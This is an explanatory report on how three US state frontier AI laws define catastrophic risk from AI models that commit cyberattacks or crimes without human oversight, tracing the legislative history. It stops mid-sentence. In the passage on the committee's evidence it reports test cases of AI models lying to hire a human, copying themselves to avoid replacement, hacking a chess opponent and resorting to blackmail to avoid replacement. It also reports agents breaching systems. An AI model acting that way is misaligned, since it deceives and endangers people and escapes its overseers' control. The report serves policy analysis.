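# Autonomous cyberattacks and crimes as catastrophic risks in frontier AI law

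## What the laws say

Frontier AI laws place duties on the companies building the most powerful general-purpose AI models. Three US states have enacted one: California (SB 53), New York (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315). Their central term is "catastrophic risk". Part of its definition covers a model that, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The laws do not name this part of the definition, so this report calls it the "autonomous-conduct clause".

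The clause presupposes software that can act. A language model alone only produces text. Developers turn it into an AI agent by connecting it to software tools, such as a command line, a web browser or an email account, and letting it work towards a goal over many steps. The agent runs a command, reads the result and picks the next command, sometimes for hours. Without a person typing the commands, it can use the same tools to fix a bug in a company's code or to log in to a server it isn't authorised to access.

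### Three laws from one template

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) came first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, and it took effect in January 2026.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version of the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 but objected in a memorandum that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed on changes with the legislature. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to Pozza, Scott and White, attorneys at the firm Wiley Rein. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repealed the first version's operative text and replaced it with text that follows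 California's, often word for word. The new text takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copies the same template. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. It also takes effect on 1 January 2027, though two of its main duties start a year later. As of October 2026, only California's law is in force of the three.

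All three laws apply to the same companies. A frontier model is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. Anyone who has trained a frontier model, or started to, is a frontier developer. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties and nearly all of the penalties fall on large frontier developers.

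New York's act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. These limits are unlikely to matter much to a company that sells its models nationwide. Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), described the three laws together as a de facto national standard.

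### The definition, piece by piece

The definition of catastrophic risk begins by requiring a "foreseeable and material risk". It covers harm that might happen and that a developer should be able to see coming, so it can apply to a model that has never harmed anyone. None of the three statutes defines "foreseeable" or "material".

The risk must be that the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model "will materially contribute" to the harm. The model need not be the sole or main cause. Under these laws, deploying a model means making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is evaluation. But the list also includes "development" and "use", so a model that a company trains, tests and runs only in its own offices can still pose a catastrophic risk.

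The harm must involve killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property. Property may be intangible, but a fall in share value does not count. The harm must also arise from "a single incident". On a plain reading, a thousand unconnected thefts of $2 million each would not qualify, even though they would total $2 billion.

Finally, the incident must involve the model doing one of three things.

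1. It provides "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. It carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft (theft by false pretense included) if a human did it, and acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".
3. It evades the control of its developer or user.

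In the weapons scenario, the model helps a human do wrong. The autonomous-conduct clause covers a cyberattack or any of four crimes, provided that the model itself carries out the act without a supervising human. The evasion clause requires only that the model has escaped someone's control and that the harm is large enough, so it can apply without a crime or cyberattack. One event can satisfy both clauses, as when an agent breaks out of a test environment and then attacks a hospital network.

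The autonomous-conduct clause covers a model's conduct if a human who did the same thing would have committed one of the four crimes, so no prosecutor has to show that software can be guilty of anything. The clause has no such test for cyberattacks, and the statutes define neither "cyberattack" nor what makes oversight "meaningful".

Three exclusions apply to all of this: information that is otherwise publicly accessible, lawful federal government activity, and harm from a combination of software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

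In a hypothetical case, a developer leaves a coding agent running unsupervised on its own servers over a weekend, and the agent breaks into a payment processor and destroys records, causing a $1.5 billion loss. The developer never released the agent, but "use" is enough. The intrusion would count as a cyberattack in any ordinary sense of the word, no human supervised it, and the loss from this single incident exceeds the limit. If the developer could have foreseen a material risk of this before the weekend, that risk was a catastrophic risk. If a criminal customer had instead directed the same intrusion step by step and caused the same damage, the case would probably fall outside the autonomous-conduct clause, because a human would have been supervising throughout.

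### What follows from the definition

None of the three laws forbids a developer from building or releasing a model that poses a catastrophic risk, or makes an autonomous cyberattack itself an offence. Other laws may do so, and these three leave them unchanged. The definition of catastrophic risk determines what a developer must assess, publish and report.

The main duty is the frontier AI framework, a public document in which a large frontier developer sets out how it manages catastrophic risk. The California Legislature listed ten topics for it, and the other two states took over the list. They include:

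- the thresholds by which the company judges whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and the safeguards it applies as a result;
- how it reviews those safeguards before it deploys a model or uses it extensively in-house;
- its use of outside assessors;
- its protection of unreleased model weights, the trained numerical values that make up a model;
- risks from internal use, including a model that circumvents oversight.

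The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with the reasons for it, within 30 days. New York's wording is slightly more demanding because it requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each topic.

The company must also comply with what it has written. This duty is enforceable, but how strict it is depends on the company's own drafting. The statutes prescribe topics but set no minimum level of safety, so a company could publish modest commitments, keep them, and seemingly satisfy the law. A company that promises to halt an agent whenever monitoring fails, and then doesn't halt it, has broken the law even if no harm follows.

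Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model, with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. About every three months, large developers must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. This may be the only regular account that state officials receive of models that stay inside the company. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

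Illinois also requires large frontier developers, from 1 January 2028, to hire an independent third party every year to check whether they have substantially complied with their framework and transparency duties. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. The law firm Latham & Watkins noted in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) that no earlier US law had required such audits of large AI developers. The framework duty also starts on 1 January 2028. The Illinois General Assembly's text sets no separate start date for incident reporting, so that duty begins when the act takes effect in January 2027.

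California and Illinois also protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against such an employee for telling the authorities that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. New York's act has no equivalent. California's version is in the state's Labor Code and repeats the definition of catastrophic risk, except that it refers to foundation models in general, without the computing threshold. It therefore also protects such an employee of a frontier developer who reports a danger from one of its smaller models.

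A large frontier developer faces penalties if it fails to publish or file a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident, breaks its own framework or, in Illinois, skips the audit. The maximum is $1 million per violation in California. In New York and Illinois, it is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the group's $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue. Only the state attorney general can sue for these penalties, and the New York and Illinois acts give victims of an attack no right to sue. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty provisions name only large ones, so smaller developers face no fine if they fail to report.

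### Critical safety incidents

Where catastrophic risk looks forward, the critical safety incident is an event that has already happened and that a frontier developer must report. All three states list the same four kinds:

- unauthorized access to, modification of or removal of a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm resulting from "the materialization of a catastrophic ...";
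- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The threshold depends on the kind of incident. Theft of a model's weights or a developer's loss of control over a model counts if one person is injured, while deception requires no injury. If an unsupervised agent breaks into a company's network and the only losses are money and data, the weight-theft and loss-of-control categories don't apply because nobody is hurt. Unless the agent also deceived its developer, the intrusion has to qualify as a catastrophic risk that came true, so the definition with its billion-dollar figure applies. For whistleblowers, California's Labor Code also covers weight theft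 that damages property, but the duty to report to the state doesn't extend to theft that damages only property.

California requires a developer to report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. New York allows 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Illinois also allows 72 hours from the point of reasonable belief. The starting point may matter as much as the number of hours, because a company that is still investigating could argue that it has not yet "discovered" anything, while a reasonable belief can arise well before the investigation ends. In all three states, if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must notify an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from public-records laws, but each state must publish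 an annual summary with the names removed, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

### Where the three texts differ

Lawyers' summaries of these laws do not always agree, and the enacted texts are authoritative. Davis Wright Tremaine listed "fraud" among the crimes in the Illinois definition, but the word does not appear there. The definition names murder, assault, extortion and theft, "including theft by false pretense", which covers swindling someone out of property but not every kind of fraud. The New York State Senate's text lists the same four crimes. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gave New York's penalty cap as $1 million per violation, but that cap applies only to the first violation. The three statutes define catastrophic risk identically except for punctuation and numbering, but they differ in the related duties.

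| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 |
| Crimes in the autonomous-conduct clause | Murder, assault, extortion, theft | Same | Same |
| Incident reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General |
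| Reporting deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

California's law also requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend every year, starting no later than January 2027, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". This requirement does not cover the definition of "catastrophic risk". The agencies in New York and Illinois may recommend changes to any part of their acts in their annual reports, but in all three states a change to the autonomous-conduct clause would require a new vote of the legislature.

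## How legislators chose the harms

The list of harms in the three state laws is based on SB 1047, a California bill that Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. After Governor Newsom vetoed it, Wiener wrote SB 53. The drafts show which words changed and when, but the reasons are harder to find. Committee staff explained some changes at length but did not explain others, including the one that halved the number of deaths required.

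The table follows the wording through six versions. All six also covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Version | Deaths or injuries | Damage | Cyberattacks | Other crimes | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, June 2024 | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million | On critical infrastructure | Serious or violent felonies | Model commits the crime "autonomously" |
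| SB 1047 as passed, August 2024 | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million | On critical infrastructure; model conducts them or gives "precise instructions" | Any crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence | "Limited" oversight, for crimes only |
| Original RAISE Act, June 2025 | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | No separate category | Any crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence | "No meaningful human intervention" |
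| SB 53, 8 July 2025 | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | Model conducts or assists in any cyberattack | Extortion, theft, serious or violent felonies | "Limited human intervention", for crimes only |
| SB 53 with the amendments of 16 July 2025 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Model conducts or assists in any cyberattack | Murder, assault, extortion, theft | "Limited human intervention", for crimes only |
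| SB 53 as enacted; New York and Illinois in 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Model conducts any cyberattack | Murder, assault, extortion, theft | No meaningful oversight, for crimes and cyberattacks |

### SB 1047

The term "critical harm" in SB 1047 would have had greater legal consequences than "catastrophic risk" has in SB 53. SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, whereas SB 53 bars no releases. The wording debated in 2024 would therefore have affected which models a company could sell.

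The text that both houses passed at the end of August, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), listed four kinds of critical harm:

1. mass casualties from the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
2. mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model conducted them or gave "precise instructions" for them;
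3. harm on the same scale from a model that acted with "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision" and did something that would be a crime if a human did it;
4. other grave harms to public safety and security "of comparable severity".

The third item was an earlier and much broader version of today's autonomous-conduct clause. It covered any crime in the state's Penal Code that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, as well as soliciting or aiding such a crime. The fourth item left the list open, so the attorney general could have argued that an unlisted harm also qualified. The bill gave no number for "mass casualties".

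Two months earlier, the third item on the list covered only a "serious or violent felony", and the model had to be acting "autonomously", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June. Over the summer, the drafters added many more crimes and allowed for some human involvement. They seem to have narrowed the item on cyberattacks, however. The June draft covered attacks on critical infrastructure without specifying what the model had to contribute, so general help with hacking might have been enough. The new phrase "precise instructions" set a minimum for how specific the help had to be.

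The bill text gives no reason for these changes. The drafters had many chances to bargain over them, since the version history in the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024) lists ten rounds of amendments between March and August.

In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection opened its case for the bill by quoting an open letter in which current and former employees of AI companies warned of dangers as severe as a loss of control that could end in human extinction. The committee conceded that the bill dealt with models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". It considered risk assessment before release the bare minimum that Californians should expect from the industry. The bill's sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and the youth-led group Encode Justice.

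### The veto and the California Report

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he didn't reject the listed harms. His objections, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) reproduced the following July, were to how the bill determined what to regulate. It covered models based on their size and cost, although smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. It also didn't take into account whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. Newsom wanted any California law to rest on "empirical evidence and science", including an analysis of where AI capabilities were heading.

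To supply that evidence, he convened a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June 2025. The report listed AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control among the risks with "unclear but growing evidence", as SB 53's supporters pointed out in a letter to the committee.

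On cyber risk, the working group quoted Google's documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reported that the model had passed an "early warning" threshold in Google's tests. Google thought a revised model might reach the critical level within the next few months. At that level, a model could cut the cost or resources needed for a high-impact cyberattack by a factor of ten or more. The working group paired this with a similar forecast from OpenAI about biological threats. Both were predictions the companies made from their own tests, and no attack had taken place. Google's threshold also measured how much a model helps human attackers, and SB 53 later left such help out of its cyberattack provision.

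The statement on loss of control was more conditional. The working group wrote that sufficiently capable systems "may develop deceptive behaviors" to achieve their objectives, including ways around the mechanisms meant to oversee them. It concluded that oversight should extend to a developer's internal testing. For actual cases, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection turned to published experiments:

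- OpenAI's GPT-4, during testing, tried to hire a person to solve a puzzle that blocks bots, and claimed to be a human with impaired vision.
- A model due for replacement copied itself onto the computer meant for its successor.
- Models that were losing at chess sometimes tried to hack the opposing program.
- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, told in a test that an engineer who was about to replace it was having an affair, resorted to blackmail.

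Committee staff were fairly careful with this material. They noted that all of it came from research settings and that experts disagree considerably about the risk. By September they had also toned down the last example, from a model that "blackmailed the engineer" to one that "indicated an intent" to do so. The experiments are evidence that models sometimes deceive people or break rules in situations researchers constructed. The committee rightly didn't present them as evidence about damage on the scale of the statutory definition.

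The California Report contributed to the choice of harms mainly by advising policymakers to look at marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what society already accepts from earlier technology such as search engines. The committee then argued that every harm on SB 53's list posed marginal risk, because causing each had previously required expert knowledge. For instance, a search engine can point someone to information about deadly pathogens, while a frontier model can explain how to make one.

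That argument works for weapons and sophisticated hacking, but less well for theft, extortion or assault, which people commit every day without any expertise. For these crimes, the committee argued instead that a frontier model can operate with little or no human prompting and so could commit crimes in ways that earlier technology could not. This is probably the best available explanation of why a law about catastrophes includes ordinary crimes.

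SB 53's supporters acknowledged that the working group did not endorse any particular bill. The passages the committee relied on for its definition don't list crimes or specify a number of deaths. Wiener's list is much closer to the one in SB 1047 than to anything the committee took from the report. The report seems to have served as a justification for a list that already existed, although nobody involved described it that way.

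### SB 53 in the summer of 2025

Wiener's new bill adopted the term "catastrophic risk" on 8 July 2025, three weeks after the California Report came out. In that draft, the harm had to involve one of four "dangerous capabilities". A model had one if it could:

- give expert-level help with a weapon;
- conduct or assist in a cyberattack;
- commit extortion, theft or a serious or violent felony with limited human intervention;
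- evade the control of its developer or user.

This draft dropped SB 1047's open-ended fourth category and replaced "mass casualties" with a number. It also doubled the damage figure, removed the limit to critical infrastructure and made evasion of control a separate category. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said a high threshold would capture "only the most dire situations", but did not explain the choice of 100 deaths or $1 billion. The figures are almost the same as those in New York's original RAISE Act, which had passed the month before, so one bill may have followed the other.

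The committee didn't explain the remaining changes either, so the reasons can only be inferred. Evasion of control may have been added because it fits the California Report's concern with loss of control. The open-ended category may have been dropped because it would have been awkward in a law that requires companies to publish how they handle each risk.

In the amendments of 16 July, Wiener agreed to lower the threshold from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. No reason for the change is on record. The committee's analysis explains several other amendments at length, such as new audits and a faster reporting deadline, but the lower number appears only in the marked-up bill text at the end, without comment. The supporters' letter that the committee printed had not asked for the change, and industry had no reason to want it.

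The same markup replaced "a serious or violent felony" with murder and assault, again without explanation. The old phrase refers to long lists in California's Penal Code that include arson, kidnapping and robbery. Naming the crimes made the definition narrower and easier to read outside California, which later helped when other states copied it. It is unknown whether the drafters had this in mind.

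The amendments of 5 September narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", according to staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in their second analysis, *SB 53* (2025), prepared for a hearing on 11 September. Staff listed several changes, including one that merged "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of catastrophic risk. The four capabilities became three things that a model does in an incident, with cyberattacks and crimes combined into one item.

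A letter from July indicates which concerns those were. The California Chamber of Commerce and other technology trade groups had told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that the bill's overlapping terms were vague and contradictory. They objected that the harm could arise from a "single incident" but also from a "scheme" or "course of conduct", and they proposed a list of exclusions. The enacted text matches much of this letter:

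- The merger removed one of the three overlapping terms.
- Only "single incident" survived.
- Publicly accessible information no longer counts, and neither does harm to which the model did not materially contribute. Versions of both exclusions had already been in SB 1047.
- The trade groups also wanted to exclude blackmail, theft by deception and cyber threats. Legislators refused, and all three remain in some form.

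The letter also criticized two phrases, "assist in a cyberattack" and "limited human intervention", because existing software could already do what they described. By September, the bill contained neither phrase. It now counted a cyberattack only if the model conducted it with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The committee listed this change under "narrowing and refining various definitions" and didn't discuss it separately, so the link to the trade groups' letter is an inference, though a fairly safe one. The new wording may combine "oversight, intervention, or supervision" from SB 1047 with "no meaningful human intervention" from New York's bill.

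This was the most consequential edit of the summer for cyberattacks. It removed attacks that humans direct with a model's help, the risk that Google's threshold measured and the California Report cited. It left only autonomous attacks, for which there was less evidence at the time. Yet the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection justified the new list in September with almost the same paragraph it had used for the old one in July.

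Legislators also narrowed the range of incidents that companies must report. SB 1047 would have required reports on certain kinds of events that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, such as a model autonomously doing something no user had requested, even if nobody was hurt. SB 53's July draft still covered any theft of model weights, and loss of control even if it damaged only property. The amendments of 16 July also added a duty to report when a model first reached one of the developer's own thresholds for a dangerous capability. By September legislators had dropped that duty and limited reporting of weight theft and loss of control to cases that caused injury, which staff counted among the concessions to the bill's opponents.

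Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, supported the narrowed bill. In its letter, the company favored disclosure duties over the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047 and argued that required disclosure would stop competitors from gaining an advantage by cutting back on safety. Anthropic had an interest in the bill, which by its own account would formalize what it and other leading developers already did. In the letter, it summarized catastrophic risk as mass casualties or substantial monetary damage and took no position on which crimes belonged in the definition.

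The California Chamber of Commerce and two allied groups still opposed the bill unless amended. In the parts of their September letter that the committee printed, they had moved on to other complaints, mainly about the exemption for smaller companies, trade secrets and penalties. Newsom had made the complaint about smaller companies himself in 2024, when he objected to regulating only the largest models. He still signed SB 53, which kept SB 1047's computing threshold and added a revenue test.

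### New York and Illinois

New York legislators passed the original RAISE Act in June 2025, before SB 53 had its definition of catastrophic risk. They used SB 1047's term, "critical harm", but limited it to harm caused in one of two ways. The first was through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second was through a model that acted with no meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human did it. A cyberattack counted only if it amounted to such a crime, and evasion of control did not count.

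If another person inflicted the harm, New York's text added three conditions. The developer's activities had to be a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct had to be reasonably foreseeable, and the developer had to be able to prevent or reduce the harm by reasonable means.

The March 2026 amendment replaced all of this with California's wording. New York's definition now applies at about half the previous number of deaths or injuries, and it covers evasion of control and every kind of unsupervised cyberattack. But it no longer covers most crimes, including arson and kidnapping, and it now requires the harm to come from a single incident.

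The reasons on record for this replacement have little to do with the harms. Hochul's complaint about inadequate specificity concerned the duties on developers. When she signed the first version in December 2025, she said the law built on California's framework and gave the leading technology states a common benchmark. That explains why New York adopted California's whole definition, but not why anyone would prefer four crimes to the longer list, which Hochul doesn't appear to have addressed.

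Illinois legislators adopted the same definition a few months later and appear to have left no separate explanation for their choice of harms. Their likely motive was again uniformity, because a company that has already written a framework for California can use most of it in Illinois. Three states now share a list of crimes that California's drafters settled in July 2025 without giving a reason.

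### The dispute over which harms belong

Some critics thought the list was too speculative. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in July 2025 that the definition captured "a wide array of hypothetical scenarios". It singled out evasion of human control as highly abstract. It argued that companies would spend time and money preparing for imagined dangers instead of demonstrable ones, and might be investigated for what a model could do rather than what it had done.

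Parts of this letter seem to address a different text. It criticized a test of whether a model is "materially likely" to cause harm and a threshold of $100 million in computing costs. Neither appears in the committee's summary of the July bill, and the cost threshold was in SB 1047. But the central objection doesn't depend on those errors. In the summer of 2025, no AI model was known to have caused anything close to a billion dollars in damage on its own.

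The bill's supporters did not dispute this, but replied that the developers themselves had warned of these risks and already promised to address them, and that SB 53 would help to "gather more evidence" about them. The committee added an argument from the *International AI Safety Report*, which an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had published in January 2025. The report argues that acting early on limited evidence may produce useless rules, but waiting for strong evidence may leave no time to act if AI capabilities improve suddenly.

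The supporters' reply is much stronger for SB 53 than it would have been for SB 1047, because weak evidence can justify a duty to publish and report more easily than it can justify a ban. A mistaken belief in a hypothetical risk could have kept a useful model off the market under SB 1047, but under SB 53 it leads only to some paperwork and perhaps some embarrassment for a company.

The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies argued that the harms were old rather than imaginary, since criminals can already use computers and the internet to cripple infrastructure with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. By the California Report's marginal-risk test, such harms shouldn't count merely because the criminal used an AI model. The September amendments can be read as a partial answer, because earlier tools could attack without a supervising human only in crude forms,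 such as self-spreading computer worms.

Other critics wanted the law to cover harms already happening. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from California, wrote to Wiener in August 2024 that SB 1047 focused on hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored demonstrable ones such as misinformation, discrimination and nonconsensual deepfakes. Newsom made a similar criticism in his veto message, faulting the bill for ignoring high-risk settings and sensitive data.

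The committee's account of the evidence partly supports these critics. Both of its analyses of SB 53 list deepfakes, bias, privacy violations and job losses among the risks that have already had "real-world impacts", and describe loss of control and widespread harm by malicious actors as less established. If legislators had followed only Newsom's demand for empirical grounding, they would have started with the first group. Instead, they chose harms by severity and novelty, then asked whether there was enough evidence to justify a light set of duties.

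That choice has a practical defence, although the committee didn't spell it out. Discrimination by an AI system usually builds up over thousands of separate decisions about jobs, loans or housing, and the company using the system makes many of the choices that matter. A law that applies to a handful of developers and counts the damage from a single incident is badly suited to addressing it. California was also dealing with some present harms in other bills. In September 2024, the month of the veto, Newsom signed several on election and sexual deepfakes.

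Fraud is the only everyday harm in the definition. The trade groups asked legislators to leave out theft by deception, but the July amendments only renamed it "theft by false pretense", and it stayed in the enacted text.

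## How large and how likely the harm must be

A cyberattack or crime by an unsupervised model counts as a catastrophic risk only if the harm would be very large and likely enough to matter. The enacted text requires the listed conduct and the large harm to occur together, but summaries of the law sometimes omit this requirement. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the deaths and financial damage as one kind of catastrophic risk and unsupervised crime as another. Under that reading, an unsupervised model that steals $500 would count.

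Like "foreseeable" and "material", the terms "materially contribute", "serious injury" and "single incident" are undefined in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a plain-text copy of California's act. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's text do not define these three terms either.

### Foreseeable and material risk

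In negligence law, a harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the same position would have expected harm of that general kind. On that approach, harm from a cyberattack would be foreseeable if a reasonable developer would have expected that its agent might break into other people's systems and do very large damage, even if the developer could not have predicted the victim or the method.

A developer would struggle to call this kind of harm unforeseeable today. The California Legislature stated its concern about "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" in the findings at the start of the act. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, agents from four developers breached hundreds of corporate and government systems in 2026. The computer scientist Stephen Casper told the Gazette that large attacks on infrastructure might not require models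 much more powerful than Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which already exist.

"Material" gives a company more discretion. Michael Borgia, a partner at Davis Wright Tremaine, said in the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* that the words "material" and "foreseeable" let companies rule out risks they can plausibly call immaterial or unforeseeable. In his view, companies would not have to "catastrophize" and could concentrate on realistic outcomes. He was speaking as an adviser to companies, and a state attorney general could argue for a stricter reading.

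A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly set a lower bar than material risk, defining "critical risk" as a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk". A one-in-a-thousand chance per year of a $5 billion loss is surely not trivial, but a company could argue that it isn't material.

In *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), a securities case about merger talks, the US Supreme Court judged whether an uncertain event was material by weighing its probability against its magnitude. By that method, the one-in-a-thousand chance would count as an average loss of $5 million a year, and the developer would need a good reason to ignore it. But no court seems to have interpreted "material" in a frontier AI law yet, and a judge could instead require some minimum likelihood, however large the harm.

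Until then, much depends on the developer's judgement. A developer that wrongly but reasonably calls a risk immaterial doesn't break the ban on misleading statements, because the ban has a good-faith exception.

### Material contribution

The developer's activities must "materially contribute" to the harm. That requirement is easier to meet than the test in New York's original act, which, as the Future of Privacy Forum noted, required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of those activities.

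If an agent broke into a bank through a flaw the bank should have repaired a year earlier, the bank's neglect would have helped cause the loss, but the agent's contribution would still be material.

Connecting the harm to the developer may be harder than connecting it to the model. If thieves copy a model's weights from a poorly guarded server and use them to run a destructive agent, the developer's "storage" of the model arguably contributed to the harm. If a customer strips the safeguards from a model whose weights the developer published, the developer will blame the customer. New York's act expressly leaves large frontier developers free to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible. California's act has no such sentence, but nothing in it stops a developer from making the same argument in court.

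### A single incident

A thousand unconnected thefts of $2 million each would fall outside the definition, even if the same model committed them all and the developer expected them, because each is only 0.2 percent of the threshold.

Whether the harm is large enough therefore depends largely on where one incident ends and the next begins. Counting by cause would make everything resulting from one piece of malicious code a single incident, while counting by victim would make a thousand robbed companies a thousand incidents. Insurers have disputed the same question for decades. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, New York juries found that the destruction of the World Trade Center was one "occurrence" under some insurance policies and two under others, because their wording differed.

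AI agents make incidents harder to count, because a developer can run thousands of copies of one model at once. If one agent steals a software supplier's credentials and uses them the same night to empty the accounts of a thousand customers, a court would probably see a single incident. It probably wouldn't treat a thousand unconnected thefts as one incident if each was committed by a different person's copy. Cases where copies share information or join each other's attacks fall somewhere in between. California's legislators removed the alternatives "scheme" and "course of conduct" from the bill in 2025, which favours a narrow reading.

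Lawyers' summaries also differ on whether the single-incident limit applies to deaths. The Cybersecurity Law Report applies it only to the property damage figure, while Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) seems to apply it to both deaths and property damage. In the statutes, the words "single incident" are followed directly by the list of things the model must do. If those words didn't apply to deaths, the list wouldn't either, and deaths would count even without a weapon, a cyberattack, a crime or an escape from control. Legislators can hardly have meant that, so 51 deaths in 51 unrelated incidents probably fall outside the definition.

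### Damage to, or loss of, property

Because property may be intangible, the term covers cryptocurrency, software and probably data as well as buildings and machines. Paraphrases are unreliable here too. Goodwin uses "property damage", which would exclude theft that damages nothing. The Future of Privacy Forum uses "damages", which would include almost any financial harm.

The California and New York acts exclude falls in share value. Without that exclusion, a drop of just over 0.1 percent in the share price of a company worth $1 trillion would pass the limit. Shares that a model stole would probably still count, because the owner would have lost the shares themselves.

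Copying is a harder case because the acts don't make clear whether it counts as damage to property. If an agent copies a drug company's secret formulas, the company still has them, but they may now be worth much less. Trade secrets are property under American law, so the company could argue that the agent damaged them.

Victims of cyberattacks often lose most of their money in other ways:

- **Ransom** is money that a victim hands over under threat, so it is fairly clearly a loss of property.
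- **Recovery costs** probably count as far as they pay for repairs, since courts commonly measure damage to property by the cost of repairing it. Spending on lawyers or on credit monitoring for customers may not count.
- **Lost business** is the most doubtful. A sale that never took place was never the seller's property, and insurers usually treat business interruption as a separate loss from property damage.

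California's act "shall be liberally construed to effectuate its purposes", and an attorney general could rely on that provision to count more harm.

### Four attacks by people

Four of the most expensive cyberattacks on record show how much these distinctions matter. People carried out all four, so they illustrate only the size of the harm.

In June 2017, Russian military hackers released NotPetya, software that made computers unusable, through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It spread around the world within hours. A White House assessment estimated the damage at more than $10 billion, as former homeland security adviser Tom Bossert confirmed to *Wired* in 2018. That figure has no public breakdown, but the drug company Merck alone claimed about $1.4 billion under its property insurance. Repairs across all the victims probably cost more than $1 billion, so NotPetya would meet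 a $1 billion threshold if its worldwide spread counts as one incident.

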